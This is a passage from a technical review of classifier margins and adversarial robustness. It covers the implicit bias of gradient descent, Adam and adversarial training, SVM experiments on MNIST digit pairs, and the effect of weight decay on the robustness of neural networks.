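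Soudry and colleagues use this difference in speed to explain why training beyond zero error can help. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory explains the rising loss for linear classifiers. When the weights are large, the loss on held-out data approaches ‖w‖ times the error distance on that data, and ‖w‖ keeps growing. The experiment is weaker evidence that training beyond zero error helps, because validation error had already fallen to 9.1% by epoch 400, when training error was still 0.07%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came before the network fitted every training image.

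Later papers relaxed some of the conditions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the limit to large constant step sizes, at which the loss can oscillate early in training. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, cover data that no hyperplane separates. If the data contain a separable part, the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin direction of that part. Otherwise the loss can have a minimum at finite weights, and then the weights stop growing and the smallest margins never dominate the gradient.

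With a bias term, usually added by appending a constant 1 to every input, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b² in the limit instead of ‖w‖². As Soudry and colleagues point out, this differs from the standard SVM solution. The resulting boundary depends on where the origin lies, so adding the same vector to every input can change the boundary's direction.

### Training time and penalty strength

Weakening an L2 penalty moves the weight vector along a similar path. For each length B, let w(B) be the weight vector no longer than B with the lowest loss. As B grows, these vectors trace the regularisation path. When the classes are balanced, the path starts in the centroid direction, which is the limit of w(B)'s direction as B approaches zero. *An algorithmic view of ℓ₂ regularization and some path-following algorithms* (2021) describes the path as moving close to the gradient's direction when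 the penalty is strong and closer to a Newton step, which corrects the gradient for curvature, as the penalty weakens.

Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that gradient descent and the regularisation path share a limiting direction whenever either has one. The result holds if the loss is convex and strictly decreasing to zero, and no finite weights minimise the average loss. For the logistic loss on separable data, the shared direction is the max-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues credit Rosset and colleagues with the earlier max-margin result for a vanishing penalty, and note that a penalty of fixed strength generally does not give the max-margin classifier.

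The two paths can differ between their ends. In the four-point example, gradient descent at a weight length of 0.58 is 28° from the max-margin direction, while the regularisation path at the same length is 16° away. At a length of 3.5, gradient descent is 5° away and the regularisation path is less than 0.1° away. The weights from gradient descent still reflect the influence that (10, 0) had on the first steps, whereas each point on the regularisation path depends only on the current loss. In this example, stopping early therefore preserves more of the average margin than a penalty that gives weights of the same length.

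Ji and colleagues show that gradient descent can also converge to a direction with a poor minimum margin when the loss falls only as a power of the score, such as 1/z for large z. In the four-point example, gradient descent on a loss with a 1/z tail converges to a direction 17° from the max-margin one. The minimum margin there is 2.13, about 5% below the largest possible, but the average margin is 4.55, compared with 3.35 for the max-margin direction. Under such a loss, points far from the boundary always keep some influence. The minimum margin can fall much further below the largest possible on other data. For a 1/z tail and inputs no longer than 1, the guaranteed minimum margin shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points, and on some data sets the minimum margin does shrink at that rate.

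Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction for a large family of losses with tails lighter than any power. With a fixed step size, exponential tails give the best convergence rate in this family, but that rate is only 1/ln t. Increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the rate to ln t/√t for the exponential loss.

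### Adversarial training

Adversarial training from zero weights also starts in the centroid direction, because no perturbation changes the score when w is zero. Li, Fang and colleagues proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) that adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training if the perturbations are Euclidean and smaller than the largest achievable minimum margin.

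Adversarial training can reach a large margin in far fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) compared how many steps each takes to reach a minimum margin of α when the largest possible one is γ. Ordinary gradient descent may need a number that grows exponentially in 1/(γ − α), while a polynomial number is enough for adversarial training with perturbations of size α. These perturbations turn any point with a margin below α into an error, which has a logistic loss of at least ln 2. Once the average loss on the n perturbed points is below (ln 2)/n, every margin must therefore exceed α. They prove that this loss falls in proportion to (ln t)²/t, where t is the number of steps.

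This result depends on taking gradient steps. If each round instead uses an arbitrary classifier that fits all the training points and all the adversarial examples so far, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the dimension, even for a training set of two points.

Li and colleagues show that when perturbations are larger than γ, the weights instead have a finite optimum, which ordinary training would also reach with a suitable penalty on ‖w‖. For the four points, γ is 2.24 and the largest average margin is 5.59. As ε rises from 2.24 to 5.59, the optimal weights shrink from unlimited length to zero, and their direction moves from the max-margin one to the centroid one. A stronger adversary therefore raises the average margin and lowers the minimum, until the weights reach zero.

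A maximum-norm attack changes the direction that training converges to, even when ε is small. The new direction is that of the unit vector that maximises the smallest value of yᵢw·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁. Li and colleagues call this a mixed-norm margin because it combines a Euclidean limit on the weights with a maximum-norm attack. For the four points and ε = 0.5, the direction is (1, 3) instead of (1, 2), and the minimum margin in the maximum norm increases from 1.67 to 1.75. The largest possible value of this margin is 1.82, in the direction (2, 9), and training converges to this direction for any ε between about 0.71 and 1.82.

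In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) proved that adversarial training converges to the same robust direction for any constant step size. Li and colleagues' proof had required step sizes exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. Feng and Paudice also improved the guaranteed rate from 1/√(ln t) to ln ln t/ln t and found a data set that attains the new rate. The data set has two positive points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and the attacker can perturb each coordinate by up to ¼. Ordinary training converges to the direction (2, 1), but adversarial training converges to (1, 0) and so stops using the second coordinate, which the attacker can reduce to zero at the first point.

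Large steps have a drawback in adversarial training that they don't have in ordinary logistic regression. For any attack radius and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct data on which the adversarial loss stays above a fixed positive value for that many steps and increases infinitely often. Convergence on every data set therefore does not imply a useful bound on training time that holds for all data sets.

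### Adam and the attacker's norm

Many practitioners train networks with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square. Adam moves each weight by the first average divided by the square root of the second, with a small constant added to the divisor to prevent division by zero. On the first step, this ratio is the gradient divided by its absolute value, apart from the effect of the constant, so every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by almost the same amount. If the weights start at zero, the first step therefore gives these weights almost equal size. The resulting classifier maximises the average margin against an attacker limited by the sum of absolute changes to the input, whereas gradient descent's first step maximises it against an attacker limited by Euclidean distance.

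On separable data, Adam without its stability constant and with suitably shrinking step sizes eventually maximises the smallest score divided by the largest absolute weight. Papers on Adam call this ratio the max-norm or ℓ∞ margin, after the norm of the weights. By the duality of norms, it measures distance in the input as the sum of absolute changes. For the usual maximum-norm attack on images, the relevant margin is the smallest score divided by ‖w‖₁. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises this second ratio, as Soudry and colleagues describe. AdaBoost is an example of coordinate descent, and it converges to the maximum if its steps are small enough.

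For the four points, the limiting directions and their minimum margins are as follows.

| Method | Direction | Sum of absolute changes | Euclidean | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Adam, no stability constant | (1, 1) | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| Coordinate descent | (2, 9) | 2.22 | 2.17 | 1.82 |

Adam has the smallest margin of the three against a maximum-norm attack, despite the name of the quantity it maximises.

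With a positive stability constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients shrink until the constant dominates the denominator. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates become proportional to the gradient after a time of order (ln(1/c))², where c is the constant. By then the weight vector is already so long that further updates hardly move the boundary. The time needed to reach a larger Euclidean margin than the first phase, before the constant dominates, can provide grows as a power of 1/c. With c = 10⁻⁸, the default in the PyTorch software library, ln(1/c) is only about 18, so the second time can be enormously longer than the first. Soudry and colleagues had observed the first phase in an experiment where Adam had still not reached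 the Euclidean max-margin direction after two million epochs.

### Networks and the distance in input space

For homogeneous networks, the theory concerns a different margin, the normalised margin. This is the smallest value of yᵢf(xᵢ) after scaling the whole parameter vector θ to length 1. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. A ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms is homogeneous of degree L (a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise).

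*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* restates the main theorem, due to Lyu and Li and to Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Once the average loss is low enough to imply that every training point is correctly classified, gradient flow converges in direction to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

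minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal. For a linear classifier, the solution maximizes the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, because ‖w‖ is also the rate at which the score changes with the input. In a network, ‖θ‖ does not determine that rate.

Two networks can give the same scores at the class centres but have decision boundaries at very different distances from them. Suppose there are 100 class centres, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, half with label +1 and half with label −1. A network has one hidden unit per centre, which outputs the positive part of x·(centre). Its score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by its centre's label, so each centre's score equals its label. An attacker can lower a positive centre's own unit slightly and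 raise all 50 negative units a little, reaching the boundary with a perturbation of length 1/√51, about 0.14. If each unit squares its output, the scores at the centres stay the same, but the small increases in the negative units add almost nothing. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary then has length 0.71, half the distance to the nearest centre of the other class.

Training can end at a fragile solution. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* cites Frei and colleagues and Melamed and colleagues for settings in which gradient flow leads to KKT points with provably smaller input-space margins than other networks achieve. It also reports a result by Min and Vidal that, for shallow networks on clustered data, gradient flow can find classifiers with certified robustness to constant-size perturbations if the network uses polynomial ReLU units, which raise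 the positive part to a power. Maximising the normalised margin is therefore not enough to guarantee robustness, which also requires assumptions about the data and the units.

The optimiser also affects which parameter norm is used to define the margin. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the max-norm result for Adam to smooth homogeneous networks. They also proved a similar result for Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In that result, the largest spectral norm of any layer replaces ‖θ‖. Neither result concerns the distance between inputs and the decision boundary.

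Even these parameter margins depend on the learning-rate schedule. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies learning rates that change as t^α. When α exceeds 1/L − ½ in a deep linear network of L layers, Adam has no margin-maximising bias of the usual kind that holds for every run, and its final direction depends on the initial weights. A constant learning rate meets this condition in any such network with more than two layers. Each run still approaches a KKT point for some weighted Euclidean norm of the parameters, but the run itself determines the weighting, so nobody can specify it in advance.

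### The assumptions and the time they require

Practical training breaks several of the conditions in these theorems. Bias terms in later layers make a network non-homogeneous, because scaling all parameters by c multiplies a late bias by c but multiplies the signal it is added to by a higher power of c. Gronich and Vardi's theorem on Adam and Muon also requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLU units, and assumes that the parameters converge in direction. The learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−0.9) for ten layers.

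Small batches matter less for gradient descent than for Adam. Soudry and colleagues observed that stochastic gradient descent converges to the same limit as gradient descent on all the data at once, and Nacson and colleagues later proved this for linear classifiers. For Adam, Gronich and Vardi cite work by Baek and colleagues in which using batches in a fixed order leads to a different limit from training on all the data at once.

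Weight decay is a more fundamental change because it stops the weights from growing without limit. Gronich and Vardi mention Xie and Li's result that any limit of AdamW, a common version of Adam with weight decay, satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under a cap on the largest parameter. With this cap, the loss has a minimum at finite weights, so points with larger margins can still have some influence on the solution.

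Real training also stops long before the limit. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* analyses a network with two ReLU units and one input, trained on the points −1 and +1, labelled −1 and +1 respectively. The best boundary is at zero, a distance of 1 from both points. Gradient descent converges to it from almost every start that classifies both points correctly, but the shortfall in the margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. The boundary's position is a difference between biases divided by a sum of weight sizes, and the difference settles at a constant while the sum grows as ln t. Under a common initialisation with zero biases, the boundary starts at zero, and training first moves it away.

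Of 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 reached a low training loss. The theory predicts a constant of at least 1 for about a tenth of these, which would need more than 10⁴⁰ steps to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the best position. The paper calls this prohibitively slow and warns against relying on gradient flow's guarantee of robustness. But a run with a constant of 1 already has about 93% of the best margin after roughly a million steps (ln t = 14). Slow convergence is therefore much more of an obstacle to reaching the exact optimum than to reaching a useful margin, at least in a network this small.

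## Experiments with linear classifiers

Experimenters can compute every margin of a linear classifier from the distance formula, so they don't have to rely on an attack that might miss the shortest perturbation. Three groups have computed margins this way on digits and artificial data to test whether strong penalties raise the average margin and whether long training lowers it. Both effects appear, but are much larger when the two classes are hard to separate.

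### Corrupted half-images

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, began with artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of every image is random noise with brightness between 0 and 1, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly, as the centroid classifier does. The shortest perturbation that reaches the SVM's boundary turns the right half grey, so an image has to look halfway between the classes before its classification changes.

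They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. Nothing in a noise image indicates its label, so even the best classifier gets half of them wrong, for an overall error of 2.5%. They trained one SVM with a soft margin, which allows training errors but penalizes them, and one with a hard margin, which allows none.

| | Soft margin | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 2.2% | 0% |
| Tilting angle | 3° | 87° |
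| Average margin implied by the angle | 33.5 | 1.6 |

The class means differ by 0.95 in each of 5,000 pixels, so the largest possible average margin is 33.6. The last row is this value multiplied by the cosine of the tilting angle.

The hard-margin SVM uses a direction that happens to put the corrupted training images on the correct sides, but this separation does not carry over to new images. Using that direction requires a boundary that almost contains the line between the class means. The hard-margin SVM has the largest minimum margin of any linear classifier on this training set, but its average margin is about a twentieth of the soft-margin SVM's. A distance of 1.6, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by 0.016, which is barely visible.

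### Threes and sevens

Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on real digits to distinguish 3s from 7s, using seven penalty strengths. They set the strength with the parameter C, which multiplies the hinge loss, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The tilting angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 4° at C = 0.00001 to 83° at C = 10. Since the classes are nearly equal in size, the average margins at these two angles are over 99% and about 12% of the largest possible.

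Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. At larger values, training error approached zero and test error rose. If the angle had risen exactly linearly, it would have been about 44° at C = 0.01, and the average margin would have been 72% of its maximum. By this estimate, the tilting that improved accuracy reduced the average margin fairly little, and most of the loss came at larger values of C, where further tilting increased test error.

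The direction of the tilt also changed with C. Between 0.0001 and 0.01, the weight vector tilted mainly towards directions in which the training images vary a lot. At larger C it tilted towards directions in which they vary little, and the weights began to look like random noise. A boundary that separates images along a low-variance direction has to pass close to them, because the images do not extend far in that direction.

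Tanay and Griffin used the same pair of digits to test whether more pixels make a linear classifier easier to attack. They enlarged the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added slight noise to both versions. An SVM had a test error of 2.7% at either resolution. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, both a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel. This supports their view that the number of pixels alone doesn't matter, but interpolation adds pixels without adding detail, so real high-resolution images could behave differently.

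A penalty on the weights protects the margin only in the right coordinates. Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data in two standard ways before training and chose C for the best accuracy each time. Normalising each pixel separately gave a test error of 1.2% and a tilting angle of about 85°. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, gave a test error of 1.5% and an angle of 90° to the nearest degree. After whitening, a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ reversed the classification.

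Both kinds of rescaling stretch directions in which the images hardly vary. A short weight vector in the stretched coordinates can correspond to a very long one in pixel space, so the penalty no longer favours a large average margin there. The whitening result is partly a numerical artefact, because rounding errors left slight variance in directions that should have had none. Still, both classifiers did well on ordinary test images despite very small margins.

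### A sweep over all digit pairs

In their 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin extended the experiment to all 45 pairs of MNIST digits. For each pair, they trained 81 SVMs on 3,000 images per class, with penalties λ evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10 million, for a total of 3,645 classifiers.

| Penalty | Training error | Test error | Average margin | Tilting angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
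| Weak | Lowest | Above its minimum | Smallest | Largest |
| Intermediate | Higher | Lowest | Between | Between |
| Strong | Higher still | Above its minimum | Largest | Near zero |

This agrees with the small-norm calculation, in which strong penalties lead to the centroid direction. It also shows a conflict between fitting the training images and keeping them far from the boundary. The penalty with the best test error is a compromise between the two and does not give the largest average margin.

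Under weak penalties, the average margin became smaller for some pairs of digits than for others. For 7s against 9s, the boundary tilted strongly, and the images' reflections across it were very close to the originals. Tanay and Griffin contrast this with 0s against 1s and attribute the difference to how hard the classes are to separate.

*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) independently measures that difficulty using linear programming, which either finds a separating hyperplane or shows that none exists. In the full training set, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are separable, including 0 against 1 and 3 against 7. The exceptions are 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9.

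Separability helps to explain the contrast because it sets a lower bound on the average margin. As the penalty on a separable pair goes to zero, the SVM approaches the max-margin classifier, whose average margin is at least as large as its minimum margin. This bound is useful when the gap between the classes is wide, as one would expect for 0s and 1s. For 7s and 9s the bound is low or absent, and the SVM can keep turning its boundary to correct a few remaining errors. Hajnal's result doesn't show whether Tanay and Griffin's 7s and 9s were separable, because Tanay and Griffin used only about half of the training images. In the smaller MNIST test set, Hajnal found every pair separable.

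At the other end of the sweep, very strong penalties gave very high training and test errors, because the hinge loss no longer determined the bias. Tanay and Griffin give the example of 1s against 8s at λ = 10 million. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the average margin is 3, the small-norm formula gives a weight vector of length 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, and a bias of 0.001 puts the boundary more than 6,000 units from the origin. No digit image is more than 28 units from the origin, so the classifier would give every image the same label.

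Such a classifier still has the largest possible average margin, but its robust accuracy is 50% at any realistic perturbation size. Moving the threshold back between the classes would correct most of these errors without changing the average margin, so a large average margin does not make them unavoidable.

### Training time on zeros and ones

Wu and Yu varied training time instead of the penalty. They trained logistic regression by gradient descent to distinguish 0s from 1s and computed all the margins throughout training. The minimum margin rose towards that of a hard-margin SVM, as the theory of gradient descent predicts for separable data. The average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling.

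Both trends continued after training error reached zero. With no training errors left, Wu and Yu's average absolute distance equaled the average signed margin. Histograms of the margins showed most images moving closer to the boundary. The average also fell on the test images, and the shortest adversarial perturbations became harder to see.

Wu and Yu conclude that the classifier became increasingly vulnerable. This is true against an attacker who can make large perturbations, but by the end of the run, robust accuracy on the training set had reached 100% for any perturbation smaller than the final minimum margin. The images nearest to the boundary had become safer, while most of the others had become less safe.

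Ten-class logistic regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed the same two trends over 1,000 epochs, but these runs are harder to interpret. Seven pairs of MNIST digits are not linearly separable, so a linear classifier cannot fit all ten classes without error, and these errors make the absolute and signed averages differ.

Logistic regression approaches its limiting direction very slowly, so how close it gets depends on how long it is trained. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), which also measures robust error exactly in linear models, reports training for up to ten million epochs for this reason.

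### Rewarding the average score

Olfat and Aswani tested whether an SVM becomes more robust if its objective includes a reward for the average score. Their artificial data had 200 coordinates, with each class concentrated near its own randomly chosen low-dimensional subspace. They repeated the experiment 100 times for each setting and tested each classifier on 10,000 new points under perturbations of various sizes. The reward improved both accuracy and robustness when there were few training points and the subspaces had few dimensions. Olfat and Aswani expect the reward to help most with small samples and warn that it may do badly with large ones unless its weight shrinks as the sample grows.

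They also trained SVMs to distinguish 0s from 1s on a tenth of the MNIST training images, and repeated this 50 times. They compared their method with an L2 penalty (on the squared Euclidean length of the weights), an L1 penalty (on the sum of their absolute values), adversarial training against Euclidean perturbations, and a method by Song and colleagues that requires a smaller margin for training points far from their class mean. The table gives the fraction of test images classified correctly.

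| Method | Perturbation 0.01 | Perturbation 0.2 | Perturbation 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.921 |
| L1 penalty | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.714 |
| Average-score reward | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| Adversarial training | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.979 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.974 |

The reward gave the highest accuracy at every size, but its lead over adversarial training at 1.0 was 0.4 percentage points, or about eight of the 2,115 test images. The table does not show how much the results varied between repetitions.

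The rewarded classifier's lead over the L2 classifier is much larger, at 6.2 points, but it is already 5.8 points at a perturbation of 0.01. Between the smallest and the largest perturbation, the L2 classifier lost 1.9 points of accuracy and the rewarded one lost 1.5. The L2 classifier's main problem was therefore poor accuracy on nearly unperturbed images, which is odd because the two digits are easy to tell apart. An excessive penalty could be the cause, since it can put the boundary in the wrong place while leaving its direction robust. Olfat and Aswani chose all settings by cross-validation but do not report the values.

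The classifier trained with an L1 penalty is more clearly lacking in robustness. Its accuracy is 99.7% at the smallest perturbation and 71.4% at the largest. The L1 penalty tends to concentrate the weights on a few pixels, and changing those pixels is an efficient attack if the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, as it was in the adversarial training.

### Easy pairs and exact margins

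Because the margins are exact, the fall in the average margin that Wu and Yu report cannot be due to an attack improving or failing during the experiment. The pair 0 against 1 is also separable, which is the theory's main condition, and Hajnal found that it remains separable when the test images are included. The experiment is therefore good evidence that gradient descent can raise the minimum margin and lower the average on real images.

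The experiment is weaker evidence about how often the two margins conflict or how much the conflict matters. Wu and Yu acknowledge that the margins need not conflict, and that highly symmetric data can avoid the conflict. The minimum margin depends on only one or a few of more than 12,000 images. Digits 0 and 1 are also unusually easy to separate, as each is linearly separable from each other digit individually. Hajnal found that no digit in the training set is linearly separable from the other nine together, so results on this pair may not carry over even to the full MNIST task.

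The perturbations also differ from those that made adversarial examples a concern for deep networks. Tanay and Griffin point out that the perturbations for ordinary linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Only their weakly regularised SVMs had the faint, noise-like perturbations typical of deep networks. They suggest that overfitting explains these faint perturbations in both SVMs and deep networks, but the resemblance is only a reason to test that hypothesis on deep networks.

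### The dispute over overfitting

Tanay and Griffin attribute small average margins to overfitting, in which the boundary tilts to fit a few noisy training points. The corrupted half-images show that this can happen. On 3s and 7s, the largest tilts also coincided with rising test error. Olfat and Aswani likewise conclude that adversarial fragility is due to overfitting, because their method improved both accuracy and robustness.

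Wu and Yu argue that overfitting cannot explain the falling average margin on 0s and 1s. In the main text, they support this by saying that test accuracy "continues to decrease during training", which would be a sign of overfitting. But in the appendix they report that neither training error nor test error ever rises, which is what their argument requires. They probably meant "error" rather than "accuracy" in the main text.

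The two sets of results are compatible. On 3s and 7s, the tilting angle was already growing while test error was still falling, so part of the loss in average margin came before any overfitting. Tanay and Griffin allow for this, since they distinguish tilt that lowers the error rate from tilt that goes beyond the best classifier, and attribute only the second kind to overfitting.

A flat test error does not rule out overfitting on an easy pair of classes. If most test images are far from the boundary, the boundary can turn a long way before any of them changes sides and affects ordinary test error. It is better to check whether robust test error rises.

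Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) ran this check on noiseless artificial data in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. They drew 1,000 Gaussian points with 8,000 coordinates each and labelled each point by the sign of its first coordinate. They trained logistic regression adversarially against changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate, with penalties of different strengths. Once the classifier fitted every perturbed training point, further weakening the penalty raised the minimum margin under attack but lowered the average margin, and both robust and ordinary test error rose. Training longer without a penalty also raised both errors.

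The classifier overfit even though every label in this data set was correct. The attack could have introduced some noise, because a perturbation of 0.1 can move about 8% of points across the true boundary. Donhauser and colleagues therefore repeated the training with perturbations that never cross it, and a moderate penalty still gave a lower robust error than a vanishing one. When they flipped enough labels to make the data impossible to separate, the robust error of the unpenalised classifier fell, because it could no longer reach the max-margin solution. A well-chosen penalty worked better than flipping labels in every case.

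Their explanation is that 1,000 points in 8,000 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the classifier has to fit each point separately to raise the smallest margin. This spreads its weights over many irrelevant coordinates that the attacker can exploit. The true classifier uses one coordinate and has a large average margin under attack but a tiny minimum margin. They offer this explanation as a conjecture supported by simulations. It also depends on their choice of a true classifier that suits the attack, so it does not show that a large average margin is always a better sign of robustness than a large minimum margin.

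In linear regression, where the target is a number instead of a class, Donhauser and colleagues found a case even closer to Wu and Yu's. With noiseless data and more coordinates than points, ordinary test error was lowest as the penalty approached zero, but robust error was lowest with a positive penalty. This happens because an attacker multiplies the effect of any weight in irrelevant directions, while ordinary error counts that effect no more heavily than other mistakes. Simulations in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) similarly suggest that robustness may require stopping gradient descent well before ordinary error reaches its minimum.

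Wu and Yu's evidence therefore rules out overfitting only in the usual sense of rising error on unperturbed test images. The classifier was still overfitting in the robust sense if its robust test accuracy fell during training at perturbation sizes that matter in practice. Wu and Yu could check this from their test margins, which determine robust test accuracy at every perturbation size.

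## Experiments that vary weight decay in neural networks

A linear classifier has one weight vector, whose length sets the scale of every score, and strong weight decay gives it a large average margin. This result carries over only partly to neural networks, because a network's score can change steeply around one input and gently around another, so no single number sets the scale. In experiments, weight decay has made small networks much more robust on MNIST but has done little for ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10. It has improved adversarially trained networks by several percentage points, apparently largely by reducing overfitting.

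### A separate scale for each input

Tanay and Griffin begin with a two-layer ReLU network for two classes. Its score is s(x) = W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and φ replaces negative values with zero. Close to a given input, the same hidden units stay active, so the network behaves like a linear classifier. The weight vector of this local classifier is the gradient ∇s(x), the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. The relation between score and distance becomes

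s(x) = ‖∇s(x)‖·d(x),

where d(x) is the signed distance from x to the local classifier's boundary. In deeper networks, the same formula gives a linear approximation to the distance from the network's own boundary.

The gradient norm replaces ‖w‖, but it varies between inputs. Suppose a network with one input, x, has the score 4x when x is positive and x when x is negative. The points 1 and −1, labelled +1 and −1, are equally far from the boundary at zero. Their signed scores are 4 and 1, so their logistic losses are 0.02 and 0.31, and the second point has much more influence on training.

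In the small-norm limit, where all the scores are small, the loss still falls in proportion to the average signed score. In a network, this average is the mean of ‖∇s(xᵢ)‖·yᵢd(xᵢ), which gives more weight to points where the score is steep. Training can raise the average by making the score steeper around some points, without moving the boundary. The average signed score is a fixed multiple of the average margin only if the gradient norm is the same everywhere.

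Weight decay limits the gradient norms indirectly, by shrinking the weights. In the two-layer network, ‖∇s(x)‖ is at most the product of the norms of W₁ and W₂, so smaller weights lower this bound for all inputs. The actual gradient at an input also depends on which units are active and how their weights combine.

The linearised distance can also be far from the true one. The network in the earlier example has 100 class centres at right angles and one ReLU unit per centre. At each centre, the score has size 1, and so does its gradient if a unit at exactly zero counts as inactive. The linearised distance is therefore 1, but the true distance to the boundary is 0.14. When the units square their outputs, the linearised distance is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.71.

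### Weight decay as a temperature

A network that sorts inputs into several classes produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities proportional to e^(logit/t), where t is a temperature, normally 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

Shrinking the weights has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the temperature. Galloway and colleagues show that in a ReLU network with L layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^L. Halving the weights of a four-layer network therefore divides its logits by 16, just as setting t = 16 would. The predicted class stays the same for every input, so rescaling a trained network doesn't make it more robust.

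During training, though, the temperature affects which images influence the boundary. If the correct class has a logit of 4 and two others have logits of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.07 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of ¼ it is about 0.000006, so the image hardly affects training. At a temperature of 4 it is 0.61, so the image still affects training even though the network already classifies it correctly. Tanay and Griffin expect high weight decay to reduce overfitting for this reason, and describe it as a simple form of adversarial training.

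At a very high temperature t, the cross-entropy for K classes is approximately ln K minus 1/t times the gap between the correct logit and the mean of all the logits. This is the multiclass version of the small-norm limit. The gap can be large even when the logit margin is small, because the correct logit can be well above the mean and still be almost tied with another logit.

### LeNet and logistic regression on MNIST

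Goodfellow and colleagues tried weight decay against adversarial examples on MNIST and found no benefit. With an L1 penalty of 0.0025, their network got stuck at over 5% training error, and smaller penalties had no regularising effect. Galloway and colleagues object that this was a single result from penalising the first layer of a network of unreported depth.

Tanay and Griffin tried again with LeNet, a small convolutional network. They trained two copies for 50 epochs, one with a weight decay of 0.0001 and the other with 0.1, and kept all other settings the same. The final test error was 1.6% with low decay and 1.2% with high decay. High decay also brought the training and test errors close together and produced smoother filters.

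To compare robustness, they took one random example of each digit and changed it until the network assigned a probability of 0.95 to the next digit. They first adjusted each network's temperature so that its median confidence on the test set was 0.95. Without this adjustment, the high-decay network could have needed larger perturbations just because its probabilities were less extreme. The perturbations for the high-decay network were larger and looked more like meaningful changes to the digits.

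This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only ten images per network and includes no measurement of robust accuracy. The perturbations also had to reach a chosen class with high confidence, so they were longer than the distance to the nearest boundary. Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear. They were unsure whether closer attention to the scale of the logits would solve this, or whether strong non-linearity is a fundamental obstacle.

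Galloway and colleagues reported a larger effect in the same year, a 40-point improvement in accuracy under attack, but for logistic regression rather than a neural network. Their model had to distinguish 3s from 7s under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They measured the improvement against a 99% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues had published.

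| Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Published baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| Difference between the class means as weights | 5.2% | 60% |
| Same starting weights, trained with an L2 penalty of 0.05 | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, L2 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, L1 penalty of 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

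Almost all of the 40 points came from initializing the weights to the difference between the class means (the centroid direction). Training from a random start with a strong L2 penalty gave a similar result, as the small-norm calculation predicts. The experiment supports the linear theory, but an error of 59% is worse than random guessing between two classes. Adversarial training did much better against this attack, although setting a few well-chosen pixels to full brightness reduced the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy to chance.

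### Batch normalisation

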